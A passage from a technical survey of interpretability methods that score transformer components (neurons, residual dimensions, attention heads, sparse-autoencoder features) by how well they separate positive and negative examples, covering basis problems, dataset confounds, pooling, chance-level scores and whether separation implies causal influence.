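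A neuron can also respond to several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues split individual neurons' weight vectors into directions that each correspond to a group of related words. Removing one direction suppressed the neuron's response to matching text and mostly preserved its response to other text. A contrast may select a neuron for only one of its concepts, but ablating the neuron removes its response to all of them.

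### The basis problem for residual dimensions

Localizer studies usually score residual dimensions. For instance, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) computes Welch's *t* for every unit in every transformer block. A residual dimension doesn't belong to any particular neuron or head, since all of them can write to it. Its value also carries forward from block to block. If block 5 adds a difference of 2 to dimension 7, that difference remains after later blocks until something changes it, so one signal can occupy many places in the ranking.

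A deeper problem is that the axes themselves are to some extent arbitrary. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R = I$. Multiply the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^\top$ on the right. The stream is now $Rh$ instead of $h$, but a matrix $W$ that reads from it still computes

$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh.$$

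Every head and every MLP neuron receives the same input as before, so the model produces the same output for every text. The residual dimensions, however, have new values. Suppose the mean difference between positive and negative examples is 3 in one dimension and 4 in another. The rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns these differences into 5 and 0. The second dimension had the higher score before the rotation and has none after it. The length of the whole difference vector is 5 in both cases, so the rotation affects the ranking of the dimensions without affecting how far apart the two sets lie.

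This trick does not work on MLP neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Rotating a vector before applying the nonlinearity generally gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. We can still reorder the neurons and rescale some of their weights as described above, but not blend them. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

Normalization layers complicate the argument somewhat. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them:

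$$\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

A rotation preserves the sum of squares, so it doesn't change this division. The layer then usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which does depend on the choice of axes. But one can first multiply the gains into the weight matrix that follows, set them to 1 and then rotate. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Rotations then have to leave fixed the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but they can still rotate every direction perpendicular to it.

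By this argument, the architecture does not make individual residual dimensions meaningful, but training may. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) discusses earlier findings that models above roughly 6 billion parameters have a few residual dimensions with values about 100 times larger than usual, and that zeroing these dimensions badly damages the model's predictions. A random rotation would spread such large values over many dimensions, so the axes of a trained model are not random. Still, a dimension's values may be large because of its role in the network as a whole and have little to do with the contrast.

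In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The parents" and compared the scores it assigned to "are" and "is" as the next word. They kept the most important components active, replaced the rest with their averages, and checked how much of the preference for the correct verb survived. They needed about 100 times fewer components when they used MLP neurons than when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, even though the output is just $W_{\text{out}}$ times the neuron activations. They chose the components by gradient attribution, so the experiment doesn't test contrastive scores, but it suggests that a researcher who wants a short list of components should score MLP neurons rather than residual dimensions.

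### Attention heads

An attention head in Mistral-7B outputs 128 numbers per token, and the basis problem is worse when these are scored separately. The value matrix $W_V$ produces the numbers from the residual stream, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the head's weighted average of them back to it. There is no nonlinearity between the two matrices to fix the axes, so for any invertible matrix $A$, not only a rotation, one can replace $W_V$ with $AW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O A^{-1}$ without changing what the head adds to the residual stream.

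The whole head is a better unit, because it has its own attention pattern. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and its score is the length of the mean difference between these vectors on positive and negative examples. MLP neurons write to the same stream, so their scores are in the same units and one can rank heads and neurons together. Heads probably have an advantage in this ranking, because each can write in many directions and a neuron can write in only one.

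One can also score a head by where it attends, for example by the share of its attention that falls on a certain kind of token. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the heads most important for following an instruction paid much more attention to the instruction's words than randomly chosen heads did. This kind of score doesn't capture what the head outputs.

### Weight rows and the Wanda score

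A row of a weight matrix produces one output coordinate, but what that coordinate is depends on the matrix.

| Matrix | A row produces | A column reads |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ | one of the two factors of an MLP neuron | a residual dimension |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | a residual dimension of the MLP's output | an MLP neuron |
| Query, key and value matrices | a coordinate inside a head | a residual dimension |
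| Attention output matrix $W_O$ | a residual dimension of the attention output | a coordinate inside a head |

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) ranks the rows of all these matrices together. Only the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ correspond to MLP neurons, and each neuron appears twice, once in each matrix. The other rows all have some version of the basis problem.

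Wanda is a common way to score weights directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues developed it for pruning, as a correction to the older practice of removing the smallest weights. A weight of 1 that multiplies an input of 10 contributes 10 to the output, whereas a weight of 2 that multiplies an input of 0.1 contributes only 0.2, so removing the smaller weight would do more damage. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

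$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

Here $X_j$ contains the values of input $j$ over all tokens in a sample of text. The original method compares weights only within a row and removes the lowest-scoring ones. Eswar and colleagues add up the scores to rank whole rows:

$$S_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\,\mathrm{RMS}(X_j).$$

The root mean square replaces the norm, which would grow with the number of tokens. (In their audit, this version of Wanda was much worse than gradient attribution at finding rows that the model can do without.)

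Neither formula involves a contrast. An obvious way to add one is to subtract the score on negative examples from the score on positive examples:

$$C_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\left[\mathrm{RMS}(X_j^+) - \mathrm{RMS}(X_j^-)\right].$$

The result is high for rows with large weights on inputs that are larger on the positive examples, but it doesn't measure whether a row's output differs between positive and negative examples. Suppose a row has weights of 2 and -2, and both of its inputs are always 3 on positive examples and 1 on negative ones. Its output is always 0, but its score is 8. A row with a single weight of 2 scores 0 if its input is 1 on positive examples and -1 on negative ones, even though its output changes from 2 to -2. For whole rows, it is usually better to record the output and apply an ordinary separation score. The contrastive Wanda score is more useful for choosing individual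 weights, which have no separate output to record.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tested a contrastive score of this kind on individual weights. Their positive prompts ordered a model to answer simple questions falsely, and their negative prompts asked for true answers. For each input they averaged the norm over the prompts in each set, giving $\bar n_j^+$ and $\bar n_j^-$, and scored the weights by

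$$|W_{ij}|\left[v\,\bar n_j^+ - (1-v)\,\bar n_j^-\right], \qquad v = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the score is plain subtraction, apart from a factor of one half. They used $r = 0.37$, so the score is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as large on the prompts that tell the model to lie. They shrank, deleted or reversed the top 4% of weights in each matrix and measured how often the model still answered honestly when told to lie. The table gives averages over five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

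| Rule for choosing weights | Honest answers |
|---|---|
| No edit | 64% |
| Weighted difference, $r = 0.37$ | 85% |
| Weighted difference, $r = 0.6$ | 80% |
| Weighted difference, $r = 0.2$ | 71% |
| Standardized difference, similar to Cohen's *d* | 66% |

The contrast is essential to the method. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues ranked weights by their Wanda score on one set of prompts alone, the edit at least doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Large weights with large inputs are important for nearly everything the model does. The threshold appears to matter too. The standardized difference has no threshold, so most inputs score positive, and for two of the five models every version of the edit failed the side-effect checks. The comparison somewhat favors $r = 0.37$, because the researchers had used that value to choose each model's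 prompts.

They also compared their rule with the one in *Math Neurosurgery* (2024). That rule ranks weights by Wanda score separately for positive and negative examples, then selects those near the top of the positive ranking but not the negative one. It excludes a weight near the top of both rankings even if its score is three times as high on the positive examples, yet it can select a weight close to the cut-off because of a trivial difference. In a matched comparison on four models, scoring weights by the size of the contrast instead gave a rate of honest answers 13.6 percentage points higher. *ConceptPrune* (2024), an earlier method, uses Wanda scores to find and remove the weights behind a concept in image generators.

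These results support using a contrastive Wanda score with a strict threshold for individual weights. They don't cover the row sum $C_i$. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, but they used gradient attribution, not Wanda scores.

### Is a high-scoring component where the skill is stored?

It may be wrong to interpret a ranking as showing where the network stores a skill. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar interpretation of activation patching. They compared a base model, Llama-3.2-3B, with an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further on following instructions. The two models have the same architecture, so parts of one can be copied into the other. One task was to answer entirely in English capital letters.

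The researchers first needed a measure of whether the model had registered the instruction. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without it and took the mean difference in the residual stream at a middle-to-late layer. For any other run, they could then measure how closely the stream pointed in this direction. Next, they gave the same prompt to both models and made one of two changes to the base model. Activation patching copied a component's activation from the tuned model, and weight patching copied the component's weights. The score for a component $c$ was the share of the gap between the two models that the change closed:

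$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ replaced}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})},$$

where $F$ is the similarity to the instruction direction, and the score is averaged over prompts.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers and neurons close to them, while weight patching identified MLP neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce a signal about the instruction, and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. Across six tasks, they also traced the inputs of the top 20 heads back to earlier neurons. On average, weight patching had also found 35% of those neurons.

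Changing the activation of a head that passes on a signal can have a large effect, even if training stored the skill in other weights. Contrastive scores have the same problem, since they also use activations and involve no intervention. If an early neuron detects the instruction, its activation separates prompts with the instruction from prompts without it, and so do the activations of later components that receive its signal. The score does not distinguish the source from these later components, so the ranking is best read as showing where the difference between the examples is visible.

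In three of the models that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues examined, the weights with positive scores were spread over all layers or were more common in the late ones, but editing weights in the first half of the network produced most of the effect on honesty. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three, editing roughly the first half of the layers was enough to get 95% of the full gain.

Weight patching finds where instruction tuning changed the model, which may not be where the base model stores the abilities that the tuning drew on. For attention heads, Sun, Zhang and colleagues copied only the query and output weights, because heads can share their key and value weights, and this may understate what heads store. They also screened neurons with a gradient approximation. Its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact method's top 1,000 by 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model but only 49% in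 a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

Dictionary features avoid the basis problem. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, and rotating the stream and the direction together leaves the feature's activations unchanged. A feature has two sets of weights, which belong to the autoencoder, not the language model. The encoder weights determine when the feature is active, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the reconstructed vector. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. A separation score uses only the encoder's output.

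In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied whether features that detect something in the input also produce it in the output. For each feature, they multiplied the decoder vector by the language model's output matrix to get the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability and rank of the best-placed token on the list.

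Input and output scores were computed for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. A contrast that selects features by their activations can therefore easily return features that are good at detecting a concept but poor at producing it.

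Filtering by output score made steering more effective. Requiring a score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average number of promoted tokens per generated text by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. With a threshold of 0.1, the average rating rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These ratings are 1.9 and 1.2 times the paper's own unfiltered results. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues emphasize is relative to lower ratings published by AxBench's creators. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07 at both layers.

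In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which an activation-based ranking puts features in the wrong order for an intervention. Gemma-2 9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They picked the example after the main analysis to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

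A feature with a low output score can still influence the output. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an output score of only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeatedly produced the word "school", as if "primary" had come just before. The feature changed the output through later layers, toward a word that was not among the top tokens on its list.

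## How do the chosen examples shape the ranking?

A separation score measures any difference between the positive and negative examples, including ones the researcher did not intend. Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons that respond to harmful requests, and takes 100 harmful prompts from one dataset and 100 harmless prompts from another. Ninety of the harmful prompts are questions, while 90 of the harmless ones are commands such as "Write a poem about autumn." The researcher records activations at the last token. Neuron Q has an activation of 4 at a question mark and 0 at a full stop. Neuron H responds to harm, and its activations in each set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

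| Neuron | Mean, harmful | Mean, harmless | Difference | Cohen's *d* | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (question marks) | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| H (harm) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.86 |

Q ranks first by every formula, and more prompts from the same two datasets would only make its lead more certain. But if the researcher pairs "How do I build a bomb?" with "How do I build a shed?", and each harmful command with a similar harmless one, Q has the same average in both sets, so it scores zero.

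Real datasets have this problem too. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a model's last-token activations. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But those trained on malicious prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca recognized only 0.4% to 15% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and most of Alpaca consist of commands.

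Wang and colleagues then made malicious prompts harmless without changing their form, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labeled 63% to 92% of these prompts malicious. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the classifiers correctly labeled 83% to 100% of them harmless. Vocabulary also misled the classifiers, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process". These were trained classifiers, but the same differences in phrasing and vocabulary would raise a separation score computed on these prompts.

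### Matched and loosely matched sets

Enkhbayar's comparison of Melville with AI-written imitations is loosely matched. All passages have the same length, but they differ in vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure. Many of the top neurons turned out to respond to short words like "said" and "took", or to commas and conjunctions. These are part of Melville's style, but such neurons would also separate many other pairs of texts. Chance alone would let about 5% of the neurons pass the 0.05 threshold, so it can't explain why nearly five in six did. With so many differences between the sets, most neurons register at least one. (The passages also overlap, so they aren't independent examples and the p-values are too low.)

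In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) matched their examples much more closely. They were looking for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. In one contrast, the positive and negative examples contain the same story about two players dividing 20 euros. The question in the positive example is what one player believes, and the question in the negative example is how much money he will have. This controls for topic, length and most of the vocabulary, but probably not for difficulty, because inferring a belief may take more work than finding an amount.

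Another of their contrasts controls for difficulty better. The positive story is about someone who doesn't know his keys have been moved, and the negative story is about a printed bus schedule that is out of date. Both require the model to track outdated information, but only the positive story involves a mind.

Minimal pairs can still leave a confound, because an ungrammatical sentence is also an unusual one. To check whether their units respond to anything unusual, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units selected by this contrast had a 13% overlap with the agreement units. The overlap was 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement, and 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the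 agreement units mainly capture syntax. However, 13% is only slightly below the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement, and the agreement units overlap more with the units for changed words than with those for other grammatical errors.

A set of minimal pairs also needs to vary the words that carry the concept while keeping everything else matched. If every harmful prompt contains "bomb" and every harmless one contains "shed", a neuron for the word "bomb" will rank near the top.

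### What a third condition adds

A third set of examples can help to separate explanations that a single contrast confuses. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* uses sentences about a social group that end in a stereotyped word ("dirty"), an anti-stereotyped word ("clean") or an unrelated word ("paper"). If a neuron is more active on "dirty" than on "clean", it may be responding to the stereotype or just to how expected the word is. The unrelated word is meant to rule out the second explanation. The study scores each neuron by

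$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{\text{stereo}}}{a_{\text{anti}}} + \frac{a_{\text{stereo}}}{a_{\text{unrelated}}}\right).$$

Averaging the two ratios undoes much of the benefit. A neuron that responds to any word that makes sense in the sentence might have activations of 2 for the stereotype, 2 for its opposite and 0.1 for a word that makes no sense. Its ratios are 1 and 20, so it scores 10.5, although it doesn't distinguish the stereotype from its opposite. A neuron with activations of 2, 1 and 1 does distinguish them, but scores only 2. Taking the smaller ratio instead of the average would give scores of 1 and 2, which correctly ranks the second neuron higher. Tsvilodub and colleagues use this approach, which is known in brain imaging as the minimum statistic. They score each unit by its lowest *t* over all pairings of a positive condition with a negative one.

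This stricter rule doesn't exclude every confound. A neuron for negative words would be active on "dirty" but not on "clean" or "paper", so it would pass both comparisons. Excluding it would take a fourth condition, with negative words that aren't part of a stereotype about the group.

The ratios are also unstable, because dividing by an activation near zero produces a very large score. The largest in the study is 707,766. If the two activations were independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio would follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Extreme ratios are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 has specialized stereotype neurons. Larger categories also have more chances to produce extreme ratios. Among the top 200 attention features, 96 come from the 962 sentences about race and 8 from the 79 about religion.

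Zeroing the top features one at a time had almost no effect. The average reduction in the likelihood of the stereotyped word was at most 0.03%, and between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the word more likely. One would expect about the same from features with no systematic influence. The researcher attributes the result to redundancy, meaning that other components carry the same information, but it could also be due to a poor selection of features. A second experiment gives redundancy some support. The researcher used a trained classifier to choose 400 features and removed them together, but the model's preference for stereotypes still hardly changed.

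### How pooling can hide a signal

Each way of pooling an example's tokens into one value misses some neurons. The table shows three invented neurons on ten-token sentences. Each cell lists the pooled value on positive examples, then on negative ones.

| Neuron | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on one word in mid-sentence; always 0 in negative examples | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
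| 0.6 on every word after the first; 0.2 in negative examples; 3 on the first word in both | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.48 | 3 / 3 |
| 2 on the last word only; in negative examples, 2 on an earlier word only | 2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 2 / 2 |

Last-token pooling misses the first neuron, the maximum misses the second, and both the mean and the maximum miss the third. The mean also dilutes brief signals, so the first neuron's average of 0.5 would fall to 0.01 in a 500-token text, where ordinary variation could easily hide it. For this reason, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a maximum to detect harmful content in a small part of a long text.

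However, the maximum is sensitive to length, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high value. If a neuron's activations are Gaussian noise, its expected maximum is 2.5 standard deviations over 100 tokens and about 3.0 over 400. This difference alone produces a Cohen's *d* of about 1.1 between short and long texts, even though the neuron carries no information. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for pooling methods, avoids this by only pairing passages whose lengths are within 25 tokens of each other.

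No method is best everywhere. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in company-related text. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in ROC area. That test favored the last token because the researchers had fitted their detector on that token.

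Pooling can also change where a signal appears to be. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tells models not to mention a concept and measures how well a classifier can still detect it in the activations. With mean pooling, the concept was easier to detect in nearly every layer than in a baseline without it, but with last-token pooling this was true only in early layers. A researcher who used only the last token might conclude that the model discards the concept after the early layers.

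### How large a score can chance produce?

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. If none of them responded to the property, a threshold of p < 0.05 would still select about 22,900. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and keeps the probability of any false positives below 5%. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons.

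Researchers who keep the top neurons need to know how high the best score would be by chance. For 458,752 independent neurons with Gaussian activations, the largest absolute difference in means would be about 4.85 standard errors by chance. With $n$ examples on each side, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations, so the largest chance difference is about 2.4 standard deviations with 8 examples a side and 0.7 with 100.

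Cohen's *d* can go even higher, because it divides by a spread estimated from the same few examples. With 8 examples a side, the largest value produced by chance is about 4, and with 4 a side it is about 13. Neuron B in the earlier example had a *d* of 6.1 from 4 examples a side. A search through all of Llama's neurons would turn up higher values in pure noise, although 6.1 looks impressive for a single neuron chosen in advance.

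Ranking by a cautious estimate reduces this problem. *RACE* (2026) ranks neurons by a lower bound on their average contribution. One could do the same with a contrast by subtracting two standard errors from the difference in means. Neuron A's difference of 3 would then become -4.1, and neuron B's difference of 0.5 would become 0.39.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the analysis found "active" regions in its brain. The paper runs a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights. On 300 film-review sentences, many activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove these correlations. But a classifier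 trained on the same activations also did better than chance, because even a random network passes on information about which words are in the text.

### Which checks rule out what?

| Check | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the top components from two halves of the data | A selection based on sampling noise | Both halves share the same confound |
| Shuffle the labels and recompute the scores | Scores no higher than chance would produce | The real labels also track a confound |
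| Repeat the contrast on a network with random weights | Separation that requires no training | The network learned to detect the confound |
| Use a fresh dataset | Quirks of one dataset's templates or sources | Both datasets have the same confound |
| Use a different contrast for the same concept | Confounds specific to one design | The shared components detect the concept without influencing the output |

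In the shuffled-label test, the researcher reassigns the labels at random, recomputes every score, records the largest, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. A real score above 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the calculation above, the test works for correlated neurons and unusual distributions. If the examples are matched pairs, the researcher swaps labels only within each pair. Eight pairs allow only 256 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.004.

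A new dataset can give a different selection even if the original signal was real. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used a trained probe to select neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predict false answers. Selections from a biomedical dataset and a dataset of web questions had no neurons in common, yet a probe trained on either dataset predicted errors on the other better than chance. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the probe had left out. The probe had apparently picked a few neurons from larger groups of interchangeable ones. Contrastive scores are less prone to this because they score each neuron separately, so near-duplicates of a high-scoring neuron also rank high. A strict top-*k* cut-off can still split such a group arbitrarily.

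Using a second contrast is the most demanding of these checks. Tsvilodub and colleagues built four contrasts for theory of mind, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgment. The units selected with each contrast separated the conditions in at least eight of ten folds of held-out examples. But comparing the contrasts revealed a difference that repeating any one of them would have missed. The communication units were mostly in the last layers, while the false-belief units were in the middle and late ones. Either theory of mind isn't a single ability in these models, or some of the contrasts measure something else.

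A repeatable ranking can also fail to show which components cause the behavior. The question-mark neuron would rank first in both halves of the data every time, but changing it might not affect how the model responds to harmful requests. Eswar and colleagues found near-perfect stability in rankings that poorly predicted causal importance.

### Dimensions that are extreme on almost any input

A trivial difference between the example sets can push the residual dimensions with unusually large values, described earlier, to the top of a ranking. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds these outliers in a few fixed dimensions, mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer and finds that they persist in later layers, so a single outlier can fill many places in the ranking.

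*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports activations of up to 13,248 in Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose a dimension is always at 13,000 on the first token and near zero elsewhere. Under mean pooling, it averages 1,083 in a twelve-token text and 867 in a fifteen-token one. If the positive examples have twelve tokens and the negative examples fifteen, the dimension gets a raw difference of 217, far above any ordinary dimension's. Standardizing makes the problem worse because the averages hardly vary within each set, so *d* becomes very large. Leaving the first token out of the average removes the effect.

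A common rule for detecting outliers flags an activation if its absolute value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. Chen and colleagues found such activations in 20 of 24 recent open models. The rule misses some large values, such as an activation of 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the median for that token is 13.9 and the ratio is therefore only about 570. It is safer to record each dimension's maximum, average absolute value and standard deviation on ordinary text, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does for whole layers, and to inspect any dimension that differs greatly from the rest.

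Shuffling the labels reveals outlier dimensions only for some scores. With raw differences, the same high-variance dimensions will top the ranking in every shuffle. A *t* statistic divides by the spread, so high variance gives a dimension no advantage when the labels are meaningless. The low overlap that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found after relabeling grammatical sentences therefore doesn't rule out outliers that respond to some trivial difference between the real sets.

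Comparing many unrelated contrasts is more informative, because an outlier may appear in most of them. In the grammar study, no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, but one Gemma unit was in the top 1% for 52. That unit may have a general role in grammar or be an outlier dimension, and its activations on ordinary text would help to tell which.

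## Does separating the examples imply influence on the output?

A component with a repeatable, unconfounded separation score may still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers who treat it as influential rely on four premises:

1. The positive and negative examples differ only in the property of interest.
2. The component's activation differs between them because of that property.
3. Later layers read the component, and what they read changes the output on this task.
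4. If the component were missing, nothing else in the network would make up for it.

The question-mark neuron scored high because the first premise was false, and a difference due to chance would make the second false. Better examples and the checks above can largely rule out these problems, but they can't show that later layers use the component or that no other component replaces it, because both depend on the rest of the network.

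### The factor that the score leaves out

Let $F$ be a number at the output, such as the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. Suppose the activations at one layer are $a$ on a negative example and $a + \delta$ on the matching positive one. Taylor's theorem gives

$$F(a+\delta) - F(a) = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

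Here $\delta_i$ is the difference in component $i$'s activation, and the gradient $g_i$ is the output's sensitivity to that activation. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how these sensitivities change. For small differences, the first sum is a good approximation, and $g_i\delta_i$ is component $i$'s share of the change in the output. The sum is complete only if the components carry everything that later layers receive, as the residual dimensions after one block do. When the components span several layers, each product still estimates the effect of changing one component alone, but adding the products would count the same signal more than once.

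The difference in means measures the average $\delta_i$ and leaves out $g_i$. It ranks components reliably by influence only if their sensitivities are similar or rise with the differences. Logarithms show how much the missing factor matters:

$$\log|g_i\delta_i| = \log|\delta_i| + \log|g_i|.$$

If the two terms on the right vary equally and independently across components, the score and the influence have a correlation of 0.71 on this scale. If the two terms instead have a correlation of -0.5, the correlation between score and influence drops to 0.5. A negative correlation between the terms is plausible because some differences in scale are arbitrary. In the ReLU example above, multiplying a neuron's activations by ten also divides its sensitivity by ten. Ranking by $|\Delta_i|\,\lVert w_i \rVert$ corrects for this, but does not account for whether later layers respond to the neuron's output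 direction.

The choice of ranking can change a study's conclusions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for language-specific neurons in 17 models and found that rankings by activation differed from rankings by activation times gradient. The choice of ranking affected which language appeared to have its own neurons, and how cleanly.

The first-order approximation also has limits. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that its error comes mainly from how later layers respond, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so one can't judge the approximation by looking at the neuron alone. The errors may be concentrated in a few components, though. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting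 Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the total error to four of them.

### Four cases

The table shows invented components that a separation score ranks badly or for which a simple ablation is misleading. (Q is a new neuron, not the one for question marks.) P, Q and R affect the output linearly. S and T are identical, and a later component passes on the larger of the two.

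| Component | Positive | Negative | Score | Sensitivity | Influence, $g\delta$ | Effect of zeroing it on positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | -2 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | -5 |
| S, copy of T | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 if raised, 0 if lowered | 3 or 0 | None alone, -3 with T |

P's score is six times Q's, yet only Q affects the output. In a real network, a measured sensitivity of zero would not quite prove P irrelevant, because an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token barely responds to small changes, though a large change could redirect it. *AtP* (2024) identifies such saturated attention as a common reason gradients miss important components.

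R has no influence on the difference between the two sets, but zeroing it lowers the output by 5 on every example. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a realistic example, in which comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that deal with the person, but not components that register that the answer is a country. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) similarly found that, in real models, neurons that stayed stable when the script or word order changed were more necessary for generating text than neurons that reacted to those changes.

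Zeroing either S or T alone has no effect because the other still supplies the 3. Researchers who ablate one component at a time would dismiss both, whereas a separation score correctly ranks both near the top. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that single interventions systematically miss such causes. Overdetermination may be uncommon in such a pure form. Mueller notes that the contributions of components with the same effect usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

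### Information that a model encodes but does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses what its activations encode. They trained a linear classifier to predict a linguistic property from the final vector that BERT computes for each word, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated both steps until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT's output layer could still identify the word.

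A classifier detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Removing this information barely changed the model's accuracy at identifying words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. For broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the classifier reached 92%, and removing the information cut word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across all six properties studied, the classifier's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the loss in word accuracy.

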